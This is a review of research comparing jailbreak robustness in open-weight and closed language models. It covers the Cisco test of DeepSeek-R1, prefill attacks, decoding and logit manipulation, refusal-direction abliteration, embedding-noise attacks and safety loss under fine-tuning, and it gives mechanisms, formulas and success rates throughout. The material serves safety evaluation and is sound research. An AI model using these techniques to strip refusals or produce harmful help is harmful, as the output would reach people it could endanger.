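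The difference between the two figures for o1-preview is a bigger problem than the sample size. Their intervals do not overlap, so the difference probably comes from different versions of the attack rather than different samples of requests. In the paper, the attack's success rate against o1-preview ranges from 6 to 56 per cent, depending on which small models guided the search. The 56 per cent figure is the better comparison for R1's 100 per cent because both come from the search that used all three small models. Cisco wrote that o1 blocked a majority of attacks, but by this figure attacks succeeded on more than half the requests.

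Confidence intervals allow for luck in the choice of requests, but they do not show how the models would rank under another attack. Sabbaghi and colleagues ran no other attack on R1 and did not report how often it complied when asked plainly. A score of 100 per cent is the highest possible, so the test could not distinguish a model with weak refusals from one with hardly any.

### Whether cheap training was the cause

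Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The methods it named were reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good results), chain-of-thought self-evaluation (having the model check its own written reasoning) and distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output).

The comparison gives little support to the idea that reasoning training or distillation weakened R1's safety. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B conventionally, without R1's reasoning stage, and it did almost as badly. GPT-4o was not a reasoning model either, and the attack succeeded on 86 per cent of requests. OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason with reinforcement learning, yet it did better than both on either reported figure. Distillation is an especially unlikely cause, because DeepSeek used it to make smaller models from R1, not R1 itself. Cisco's post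 did not say which size of R1 the team tested, though, and one reader asked about it.

Filters may also account for some of the differences. The team tested Llama without Llama Guard, Meta's separate classifier, but tested the closed models through their developers' services, which may have applied filters of their own. Cygnet, a modified Llama 3 with a strict safety filter, complied with at most one request in 50 under every version of the attack.

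Comparing models with the same starting point is a better way to look for the cause. DeepSeek built both R1 and its ordinary chat model, V3, on one base model, so their pretraining was identical. The company compared the two in a safety report within *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), using 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, first asked plainly and then combined at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o judged the replies.

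| Model | Unsafe when asked plainly | Unsafe under jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

R1 was only moderately worse than V3 on plain questions but nearly 50 points worse under attack. The two models shared the same low-cost first stage of training, so that stage cannot explain the difference, and what DeepSeek did afterwards must have contributed. The training for reasoning may have weakened refusals, or DeepSeek may have done too little safety training alongside it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found some evidence that R1 was much less safe than V3, and points to the lack of extensive safety training. The comparison with V3 cannot separate these two explanations, although o1's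 low rate suggests that a reasoning model need not be easy to jailbreak.

The evidence is more mixed for plain requests, which don't use a jailbreak. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, found that R1 gave safe replies to 51.6 per cent of a broad set of harmful requests, compared with 38.8 per cent for V3. When asked to help with cyberattacks, R1 replied safely less often than V3, at 7.4 per cent compared with 14.6 per cent. R1's reasoning training therefore did not reduce safety on every kind of plain request, and the large loss in DeepSeek's own figures was in robustness to jailbreaks.

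Cisco's point about distillation is better supported for the smaller models. DeepSeek made its 70-billion-parameter version by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on R1's output. Zhou and colleagues found that this version was less safe than the original Llama on all four sets of harmful requests they tested. On one set, the share of safe responses fell from 70.4 to 43.2 per cent. They suspect that the extra training weakened Llama's existing refusal behaviour. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six distilled models with their originals on Chinese questions and found smaller drops in safety, of roughly one to five percentage points.

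### When "R1" is not R1, and the rival is a service

The distilled models complicated other comparisons too. Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, sent 1,260 harmful prompts to each model and confirmed 151 unsafe replies from "DeepSeek-R1" (12.0 per cent) and 15 from OpenAI's o3-mini (1.2 per cent). But their R1 was the 70-billion-parameter distilled version, which they ran on their own server because the full model was too large. They had early access to o3-mini through OpenAI's API, which rejected 565 of the prompts as policy violations, apparently before they reached the model. The researchers counted these as safe and said that they had tested OpenAI's whole system.

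The tenfold difference is therefore weak evidence of how well OpenAI had trained o3-mini. Without the filter, o3-mini might have refused all 565 prompts it blocked or answered all of them, so the model's unsafe rate could be anywhere from 1.2 to 46 per cent. Arrieta and colleagues had previously run the same prompts on GPT-4o without this filter. Their automatic judge flagged 79 replies from GPT-4o and 161 from the distilled R1, so in that comparison the open model was about twice as likely to give an unsafe reply.

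Zhou and colleagues tested the full R1 and also found o3-mini much safer, with safe replies to 70.1 per cent of the broad set and 80.9 per cent of the cyberattack requests. To check for excessive refusal, they asked both models 250 harmless questions that sounded dangerous. R1 fully answered 96.0 per cent and o3-mini 92.8 per cent, so o3-mini's safety score did not come from refusing everything. A filter on OpenAI's side may still have raised that score.

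In one of their tests, each model had to run a phishing conversation with another model playing the victim. R1, its distilled version and V3 attempted the attack every time, and Llama 3.3 did so in 96 per cent of conversations. A judge scored R1's social engineering at 2.89 out of 5 and V3's at 2.17. R1's help would therefore be more useful to a criminal, but the two models have the same attack success rate because it measures only whether they complied.

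*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) covered more attacks but again used only distilled versions of R1, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Its comparison with GPT-4 Turbo on HarmBench requests shows how much the ranking depends on the attack. The researchers report that OpenAI's API applied no extra moderation.

| Method | R1 distilled, 32B | GPT-4 Turbo |
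|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 40.0% | 9.7% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt | 36.7% | 22.3% |
| TAP, which explores many rewritings at once | 52.8% | 57.7% |
| Persuasion | 19.4% | 11.6% |

GPT-4 Turbo refused far more plain requests than the distilled model, but TAP removed that advantage, raising GPT-4 Turbo's compliance rate by 48 points and the distilled model's by only 13. Much of the distilled model's weakness was in coverage, since it complied with 40 per cent of requests without any attack, and most attacks raised that rate only slightly or even lowered it.

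In later tests, the rankings also varied with the attack used. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reported an attack exploiting very long reasoning that succeeded on 100 per cent of HarmBench requests against R1 and 99 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model. Three other attacks had reached only 44 to 69 per cent on Gemini. In November 2026 He and Li ran PAIR on 80 HarmBench requests and found DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro more robust than two closed models: the attack succeeded on 9 per cent of requests against V4-Pro, 24 per cent against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 30 per cent against GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Yet the public jailbreak that Struppek and colleagues tried on V4-Pro worked every time.

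Security companies also published tests of R1. Fortune (2025) reported that KELA, which monitors cybercrime, called R1 "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT after an old jailbreak worked on it. According to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek 'highly vulnerable' to generating harmful content, study reveals*, Enkrypt AI found it easy to obtain hate speech and criminal material from R1, and its chief executive recommended guardrails and continuous monitoring. These companies have a commercial interest in the problem, as does Cisco, whose post recommended third-party guardrails and mentioned its own AI Defense product. That interest doesn't invalidate their results, which agree with academic findings that R1 was weak, but it makes it more important to see the full method and the scores of all the models.

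In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI (2025) tested R1 alongside GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that their developers then let customers fine-tune. They concluded that the three closed models' guardrails, like R1's, were illusory and easy to remove.

### How the result travelled

Press reports differed mainly in which comparison they chose. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, compared R1 only with o1-preview, whose attack success rate was 26 per cent. He also described the test as 50 common jailbreak prompts, although it was 50 harmful requests with many machine-written prompts for each. Tangermann, in *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, mentioned only near the end that Llama had done almost as badly. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to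 ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* listed all six models and gave the range of the others' scores. A reader who saw only the comparison with o1-preview could easily have concluded that a Chinese company had been reckless where American ones were careful.

Some of Cisco's readers objected to this framing. One commented that the chart showed Llama and GPT-4o doing little better, and the figures support this for Llama. Another asked how confident Cisco was about the effect of cheap training, and thought it more likely that DeepSeek had put little effort into safety. DeepSeek's comparison of R1 with V3 is consistent with that explanation. Even if both objections are right, R1 was very easy to jailbreak.

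Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's bioweapons tests in a ChinaTalk interview that Schneider (2025) published on 5 February as *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. The tests checked whether models would provide information about bioweapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei said DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had no blocks at all against producing such information. This is a claim about coverage, since a model with no blocks needs no jailbreak. He gave no figures, and he was speaking as a competitor who wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China. But he also said he did not think the models of the time were "literally dangerous in this way", and that the security difference between open and closed models was, for some purposes, overblown.

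Chinese commentators paid more attention to Dario Amodei's motives than to the test. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto* translated several of their replies. One commentator agreed that AI safety mattered but warned against using it as a shield for technological hegemony. Another accused Amodei of double standards for criticising DeepSeek while inviting its engineers to work in the United States.

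Governments acted against DeepSeek at about the same time, though not necessarily because of jailbreaks. Italy blocked the app to protect users' data, and the governor of Texas banned it from government devices. Jailbreak results had a clearer political use that autumn, when CAISI published its own comparison. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios (*AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*) that he hoped the report would win more support for a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices.

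DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Dyos asked for comment. In a later safety report, it conceded that R1 did much worse than other models on HarmBench and attributed this to requests involving intellectual property, such as one for the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song. Such requests cannot explain the Cisco result, because Sabbaghi and colleagues drew their 50 requests from HarmBench's standard set, which is separate from its copyright set.

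The report also concludes that jailbreaks are a more serious problem for open models, because people who run them locally have no risk-control system. DeepSeek's filter cut R1's unsafe replies under attack from 85.9 per cent to 4.3 per cent. But V3, which is also open and was tested without the filter, was only six points worse than GPT-4o, whose score included any protection on OpenAI's servers. Without the filter, R1 did far worse than both, so most of its weakness came from how DeepSeek had trained it.

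## Attacks that need control of decoding or access to the weights

Someone who runs an open-weight model locally can do more than write clever prompts, because they control the numbers inside the model and also decoding, the step in which a program turns the model's scores into text. They can write the first words of the reply, change how the program picks each token, or erase the internal signal that leads to a refusal. Most users of closed models can do none of this, although some services used to allow the first two.

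### Why a few forced words undo a refusal

A model picks each token from a probability distribution that depends on the request $x$ and on the reply so far:

$$y_t\sim P(\cdot\mid x,\;y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first $k$ tokens, $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_k$, and the model takes over from there:

$$y_{k+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid x,\;\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_k)$$

The model receives the request and the opening as one text. If the opening reads like the start of a helpful answer, the most likely continuation is usually more of that answer.

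Ordinary safety training does little to prevent this, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product of two factors:

$$P(h\mid x)=P(h_1\mid x)\times P(h_2,h_3,\dots\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can make a complete harmful answer very unlikely by reducing only the chance that the model starts one. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a harmful answer and a 90 per cent chance of finishing it once started. A user who asks for the answer will get it about once in 1,100 tries, while an attacker who supplies its first token will get it nine times in ten.

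The usual training methods do not close this gap. People who write example refusals do not write ones that begin by helping and then stop. Reinforcement learning scores only the replies that the model itself produces, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening that could lower its reward.

Qi and colleagues tested the idea on small models from Meta (Llama) and Google (Gemma). Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its replies to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. The researchers then took the base versions of both models, which had no safety training, and forced their replies to begin with a refusal phrase. The most effective phrase was almost enough to make these models look safe, cutting harmful replies from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma.

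They also compared each chat model with its base version, token by token, along the same harmful answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_{v}P_{\text{chat}}(v)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v)}{P_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones, so safety training mostly changed how the reply begins.

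If shallow training causes the weakness, deeper training should reduce it. Qi and colleagues retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples, many of which began as harmful answers and then switched to refusals. They mixed in ordinary conversations to preserve the model's usefulness.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
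| Optimised suffix (the 2023 method of Zou and colleagues) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The retraining helped against all four attacks, which supports the explanation. It helped least against the suffix attack, so a shallow refusal is probably only part of why suffixes work. All the prefills were openings of straightforward harmful answers, so a more inventive attacker might have done better against the retrained model.

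*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for three models. At positions 20 to 100 of the reply, a staged training method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, and the models also resisted prefills better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models still produce an internal signal of harmfulness deep into a reply. The signal is clearest when the program running the model reinserts, partway through the reply, the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. A host could use this signal to stop a harmful reply, but someone running the model at home would leave the check out.

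### Fifty open-weight models under prefilling

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, February 2026) reports the fullest test of prefilling. The researchers, all at FAR.AI, tried 23 strategies on 50 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Z.ai. Their main test set had 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request they prepared five prefills per strategy, or 115 in all. An uncensored open-weight model wrote most of the prefills, so an attacker would need little skill.

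Two judge models scored each reply without seeing the prefill, and a reply counted as a success only if both rated it as strong help. The study reports two success rates. The best-strategy rate is the share of requests on which the most effective strategy worked with at least one of its five prefills. The any-strategy rate is the share on which at least one of the 115 prefills worked.

| Model | Best strategy | Any strategy |
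|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 74% | Near 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, Qwen3-Next Instruct | Over 90% | Near 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prefill in the reasoning stage | At most 25% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning stage skipped | 92% | At least 99% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 32% | 75% |

The any-strategy rate describes a patient attacker, but patience is cheap on one's own computer, where nobody counts the tries or bans the account.

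Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without a prefill, which shows how much prefilling adds. The May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83 per cent of requests in this test, so prefilling could add at most 17 percentage points to its any-strategy rate. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused far more often without a prefill. Models with near-100 per cent rates under prefilling can therefore differ widely in how often they refuse without it.

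Across six of the newest models, prefilling the response with a generic phrase of agreement succeeded on an average of 19.6 per cent of requests. Agreement that named the topic succeeded on 47.1 per cent, and the best of the more elaborate strategies on 73.7 per cent. Testing only a stock phrase would therefore make these models seem fairly resistant to prefilling.

The two partly resistant models both reason before they answer. When the researchers prefilled gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, it usually noted that the request was disallowed and then refused. When they made it skip the reasoning stage, its resistance almost disappeared, but its score on a set of mathematics problems also fell from 96.2 per cent by 10 to 54 points, depending on the strategy. A prefill that imitated gpt-oss's own safety reasoning succeeded on 92.2 per cent of requests and lowered the mathematics score by only 4.8 points.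 For Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored prefill raised the attack success rate from 32 to 54.8 per cent, and ending the reasoning early raised it to 83.8 per cent.

Other reasoning models often produced the harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes, because the reasoning often contained well-organised instructions or working code. That is right for a local user, who can read everything the model writes, but would be wrong for a service that hides the reasoning.

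Larger models were no safer than smaller ones from the same family, and in one Qwen family they did worse. The researchers conclude that training matters more than size, which fits the resistance they found in gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next Thinking. They did not test any closed models, and most of their requests needed general knowledge rather than specialist reasoning. They also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct.

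### Prefilling on closed services

Claude users could once prefill the model's replies too. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide for programmers, called prefilling a "powerful technique" for skipping preambles and keeping replies in a fixed format. Qi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that attackers could also use it.

Anthropic withdrew prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for that model describes this as part of an API change and adds that prefilling "was a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". The later release notes for Haiku 5.5 mention only compatibility, so the system card is the better evidence that safety played a part. The restriction also applies on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. Agno, which makes software for building AI agents, describes a fix for the resulting errors on all three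 companies' platforms in its release note *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

Withdrawing prefilling did not change the model's weights. Anthropic kept it available to the automated auditor that tests Opus 4.6, and told the program scoring the tests that behaviour under a prefill was not an opportunity for real-world misuse. An outside tester whose prefill returns an error cannot tell from it whether Opus 4.6 resists prefills better than open-weight models do.

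In a related attack that remains possible, a customer sends a false conversation history in which Claude has already helped with something harmful, and then asks for more. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 is vulnerable to this, though less so than other models.

OpenAI's API does not offer prefilling. When a programmer asked for it on the company's forum, an OpenAI engineer replied that "it's so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training". Kien Do, a software developer at the security company TrendAI, quotes this reply in an account of testing prefilling on several services in 2026. Do made 420 attempts on each model, using 14 kinds of prefill to ask for malicious code or for the model's hidden instructions.

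| Model | Weights | Where Do reached it | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | Google Cloud | 15.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Closed | Google Cloud | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | TrendAI's own server | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | Microsoft Azure | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Open | TrendAI's own server | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | Google Cloud | Prefill rejected |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Amazon Bedrock | Prefill rejected |

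The two most vulnerable models in this test were closed ones. The attack succeeded in under 4 per cent of attempts on GPT-4o and the two Qwen models, so the table shows no advantage for closed models once an interface accepts the prefill. But it is weak evidence that the open models are robust. Do's study counted single attempts, while Struppek and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of several prefills worked. The requests also differed, and one of the successes that Do prints is a harmless one-line demonstration script of the kind found in web security tutorials.

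DeepSeek-R1's result shows that a host can block prefilling for an open-weight model too. Amazon's service rejects any request whose last message is not from the user. An attacker can avoid this block by leaving the service, since common programs for running models locally accept prefills by default. DeepSeek's own API also accepted them when FAR.AI tested V4-Pro through it.

Anthropic restricts customers further in newer Claude models. According to its *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, customers can no longer switch off the model's reasoning or force it to call a particular tool, and replies omit the text of the reasoning unless the customer asks for it. The model may also decline to reproduce its reasoning in the answer. Anthropic gives no safety motive for the first two changes. The gpt-oss results suggest that the restrictions could still matter for safety, because that model lost most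 of its resistance when an attacker made it skip its reasoning. Other models put harmful material in reasoning that a local user could read.

Blocking the prefill interface may become less important if models learn to notice prefills themselves. In 2026 research cited by Do, some newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 in particular, could detect that someone had inserted text into their side of a conversation.

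### Changing how the next token is chosen

An attacker can also leave the reply blank and interfere with the choice of each token. For every token $i$ in its vocabulary, the model computes a logit $z_i$, a score that can be any number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more predictable when it is low and more random when it is high.

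Suppose only three tokens can begin a reply. One starts a refusal and has a logit of 6, one starts an answer with a logit of 3, and one starts something irrelevant with a logit of 1. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these logits are about 403, 20 and 2.7, which add up to about 426. The chance of a refusal is $403/426$, or 94.6 per cent. An attacker who controls decoding or the weights can lower this chance in several ways.

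| What the attacker does | Refusal | Answer | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.6% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| Doubles the temperature | 76.6% | 17.1% | 6.3% |
| Adds 4 to the answer token's logit | 26.8% | 73.0% | 0.2% |
| Forbids the refusal token | 0% | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| Adds the difference between two small models | 11.8% | 87.6% | 0.6% |

If safety training is shallow, the first token largely determines what follows, and even the modest change in the second row becomes serious over repeated tries. With ten independent tries, the chance of getting at least one answer would be 38 per cent at the original temperature and 85 per cent at twice that temperature.

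In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues used this weakness to jailbreak open models by sampling replies under many decoding settings. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat and got a harmful reply to 54.9 per cent of their own requests and 84.3 per cent of Huang's. After the retraining described above, the rates fell to 11.3 and 1.0 per cent.

The rule for discarding unlikely tokens also matters. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the highest-scoring tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. In the example, a top-p total of 90 per cent would keep only the refusal token, while top-k with two tokens would keep the answer as well. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) used a program to search through the possible replies of Llama 3.1 8B. The program found a harmful reply for more than 90 per cent of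 requests under every top-k setting tested, and for notably fewer under top-p. These figures count the requests for which the search found a possible harmful reply, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user would get one.

Forbidding the refusal token is a simple case of forcing the model to output low-ranked tokens. In the general attack, the model writes normally except wherever the text turns towards a refusal, where the attacker chooses a token that the model ranked lower. This works because safety training ranks harmful continuations lower but doesn't remove them. The attacker has to see the lower-ranked candidates and make the model continue from the chosen one, so a host that hides token probabilities and rejects prefills blocks both steps.

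The last row of the table uses one model to steer another. The attacker takes two versions of a small model, one with its safety training and one without, and adds the difference between their logits to those of the large model:

$$z_i'=z_i+(u_i-s_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit from the small unsafe model and $s_i$ the logit from the small safe one. The example assumes that $u_i - s_i$ is −2 for the refusal token, +3 for the answer token and 0 for the irrelevant one. The large model supplies the knowledge, and the difference between the small models' logits shifts its output away from refusal. The attacker does not have to modify the large model but needs its logits at every step, which a hosted service can withhold.

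Sampling settings are harder to classify because many hosted services have offered them as an ordinary feature. Anthropic removed temperature, top-p and top-k from the main functions of its Python library in August 2026, describing them as long-deprecated and giving no safety reason. Its servers can also reject these settings for some newer models, which is a stronger barrier than removing them from the library. A customer can still repeat a request many times at the default settings, so the host needs monitoring and usage limits to prevent attacks by repetition.

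Restricting the form of an answer may have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse less when they must answer questions about hazardous knowledge with a single letter. A low refusal rate on a multiple-choice test may therefore be a poor guide to how often the same model would refuse to explain the answer.

### Removing refusal from inside the model

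Full access to the weights allows a more direct attack. As a model processes text, each layer updates a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have often found that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so moving an activation along that direction makes the concept more or less prominent.

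Refusal seems to work this way too, according to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They gave 13 open-weight chat models sets of harmful and harmless instructions, and subtracted the average activation for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones:

$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This gave many candidate directions, one for each layer and token position they examined, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best. To remove it from an activation $x$, they subtracted the part of $x$ that lies along it:

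$$x'=x-\hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}x)$$

The vector $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. In two dimensions, with refusal as the vertical axis, removing the refusal component would change the activation $(3,4)$ to $(3,0)$ and leave the other component unchanged.

The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before the change and far fewer after it. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, these results show that the direction helps to cause refusals and is not merely correlated with them.

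An attacker can make the change permanent by editing the weights so that no layer can write anything along the refusal direction. This edit, called abliteration, produces an ordinary model file that anyone can share. It needs no retraining and no examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues put its computing cost at less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters, and measured its effect with 159 HarmBench requests.

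| Model | Plain request | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With Llama 2's default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, the larger model still refused most requests. But anyone who can edit the weights can also delete the system prompt, so the last column is the better guide to what an attacker would get.

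The edit did little other damage. For the largest model in each of five families, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because it includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes similar to those the models would refuse.

Arditi and colleagues also examined how a suffix attack works inside one small Qwen model. The suffix drew the model's attention away from the harmful instruction, and the signal along the refusal direction fell to about the level seen with a harmless request. The result covers only one suffix and one model, but it suggests that some prompt attacks and weight edits disable the same mechanism.

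Later research has found that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks the model cannot do, and found a different direction for each. Steering along any of them changed behaviour in much the same way, but removing one left other components of refusal in place. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found the same year that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

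Abliteration is still practical. Struppek and colleagues gave three abliterated models five tries at each of 179 requests, without prefills. Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful help with 78.2 per cent of the requests, Qwen3-Next Instruct with 91.6 per cent and gpt-oss-120b with 98.3 per cent. Prefilling the original models with every available strategy worked about as well.

The two methods differed more in the quality of the answers. Struppek and colleagues took the best answer from each method for each request and had GPT-5.2 compare them for clarity, completeness and depth. It chose the prefilled answer in 86.9 per cent of cases for gpt-oss-120b, but the abliterated one in 85.8 per cent for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2 per cent for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Prefilling's best answer came from many more attempts, so abliteration, which edits the weights, probably does produce better answers on the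 Qwen models, an advantage that the success rate alone would not show.

### Adding noise to the input

An attack from October 2026 needs neither a clever opening nor a search for the refusal direction. Before a model processes a prompt, it converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, added small random numbers to the embeddings and let the model carry on as usual:

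$$\tilde E=E+Z,\qquad Z_{ij}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Each entry of $Z$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Different noise gives a different reply, which may be a refusal, nonsense or a harmful answer, so the attacker draws new noise until a harmful answer appears. One likely reason is that developers train refusals on the embeddings of real text, and a slightly shifted prompt can keep its meaning while falling outside what the training covered.

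The researchers tested six small open-weight models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests. Every model eventually gave a harmful reply to every request, usually within 20 tries, and the first harmful reply typically came within a minute.

| Model | No attack, 20 tries | Removing refusal directions | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 94% | 100% |
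| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 96% | 100% |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 93% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 89% | 100% |

The first three rows provide most of the evidence, since Mistral-7B and SmolLM3-3B answered nearly everything without an attack. The comparison in the last two columns is slightly biased towards noise, because Dubey and colleagues gave it more than 20 tries on the hardest requests and chose the amount of noise for each model. However, they report that extra tries did not help the other methods. They counted a reply as harmful even if it supplied only part of what the request asked for. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies, and they read every one that it marked as unsafe. They did not test large models, so the attack may work less well on those.

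The attacker must be able to change the embeddings that enter the model but doesn't need to know the weights. An ordinary hosted service accepts text and computes the embeddings itself, so its users can't add the noise. They can't change activations either.

Outsiders therefore cannot run these attacks on closed models, so the attacks' success against open models cannot be compared with results on closed ones. Arditi and colleagues warn that their finding may not extend to the leading proprietary models, but assuming that those models' weights are more robust would be just as risky. Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.6 included "helpful-only" versions with the harmlessness training removed, so a closed model's abilities do not depend on its refusals either. Fine-tuning is the only way of changing weights that closed developers have sold to customers, and it allows a more direct comparison.

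## How long safety training lasts under fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Companies use it to give a model their house style or improve it at one task. A model's fine-tuning durability is how much further training its safety behaviour withstands. After OpenAI began selling fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, researchers could compare the durability of open-weight and closed models by giving both the same extra training.

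### What a durability test measures

A tester first records how many harmful requests the model complies with and how well it does on ordinary tasks, then fine-tunes the model and repeats both measurements. The ordinary tasks are included because fine-tuning can damage a model's other abilities. A study should report how much training it used, giving the number of examples, passes over them (epochs) and updates to the weights, as well as the cost.

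One way to turn this into a single number is

$$n^*=\min\{\,n:\ \mathrm{ASR}(n)\ge\tau\ \text{ and }\ C(n)\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,C(0)\,\}$$

Here $\mathrm{ASR}(n)$ is the attack success rate after $n$ updates and $C(n)$ is the score on ordinary tasks. The tester chooses $\tau$, the compliance rate that counts as failure, and $\varepsilon$, the loss of ability an attacker would accept. A more durable model has a higher $n^*$. Most studies report only one or two points on this curve, which can mislead.

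In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same ten examples, which contained nothing openly harmful but trained the models to obey. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. The table shows the share of replies to which a GPT-4 judge gave the worst score on a five-point scale.

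| Passes over the ten examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | Llama-2-7B-Chat (open) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 54.2% |
| 5 | 49.1% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 87.3% | 68.2% |

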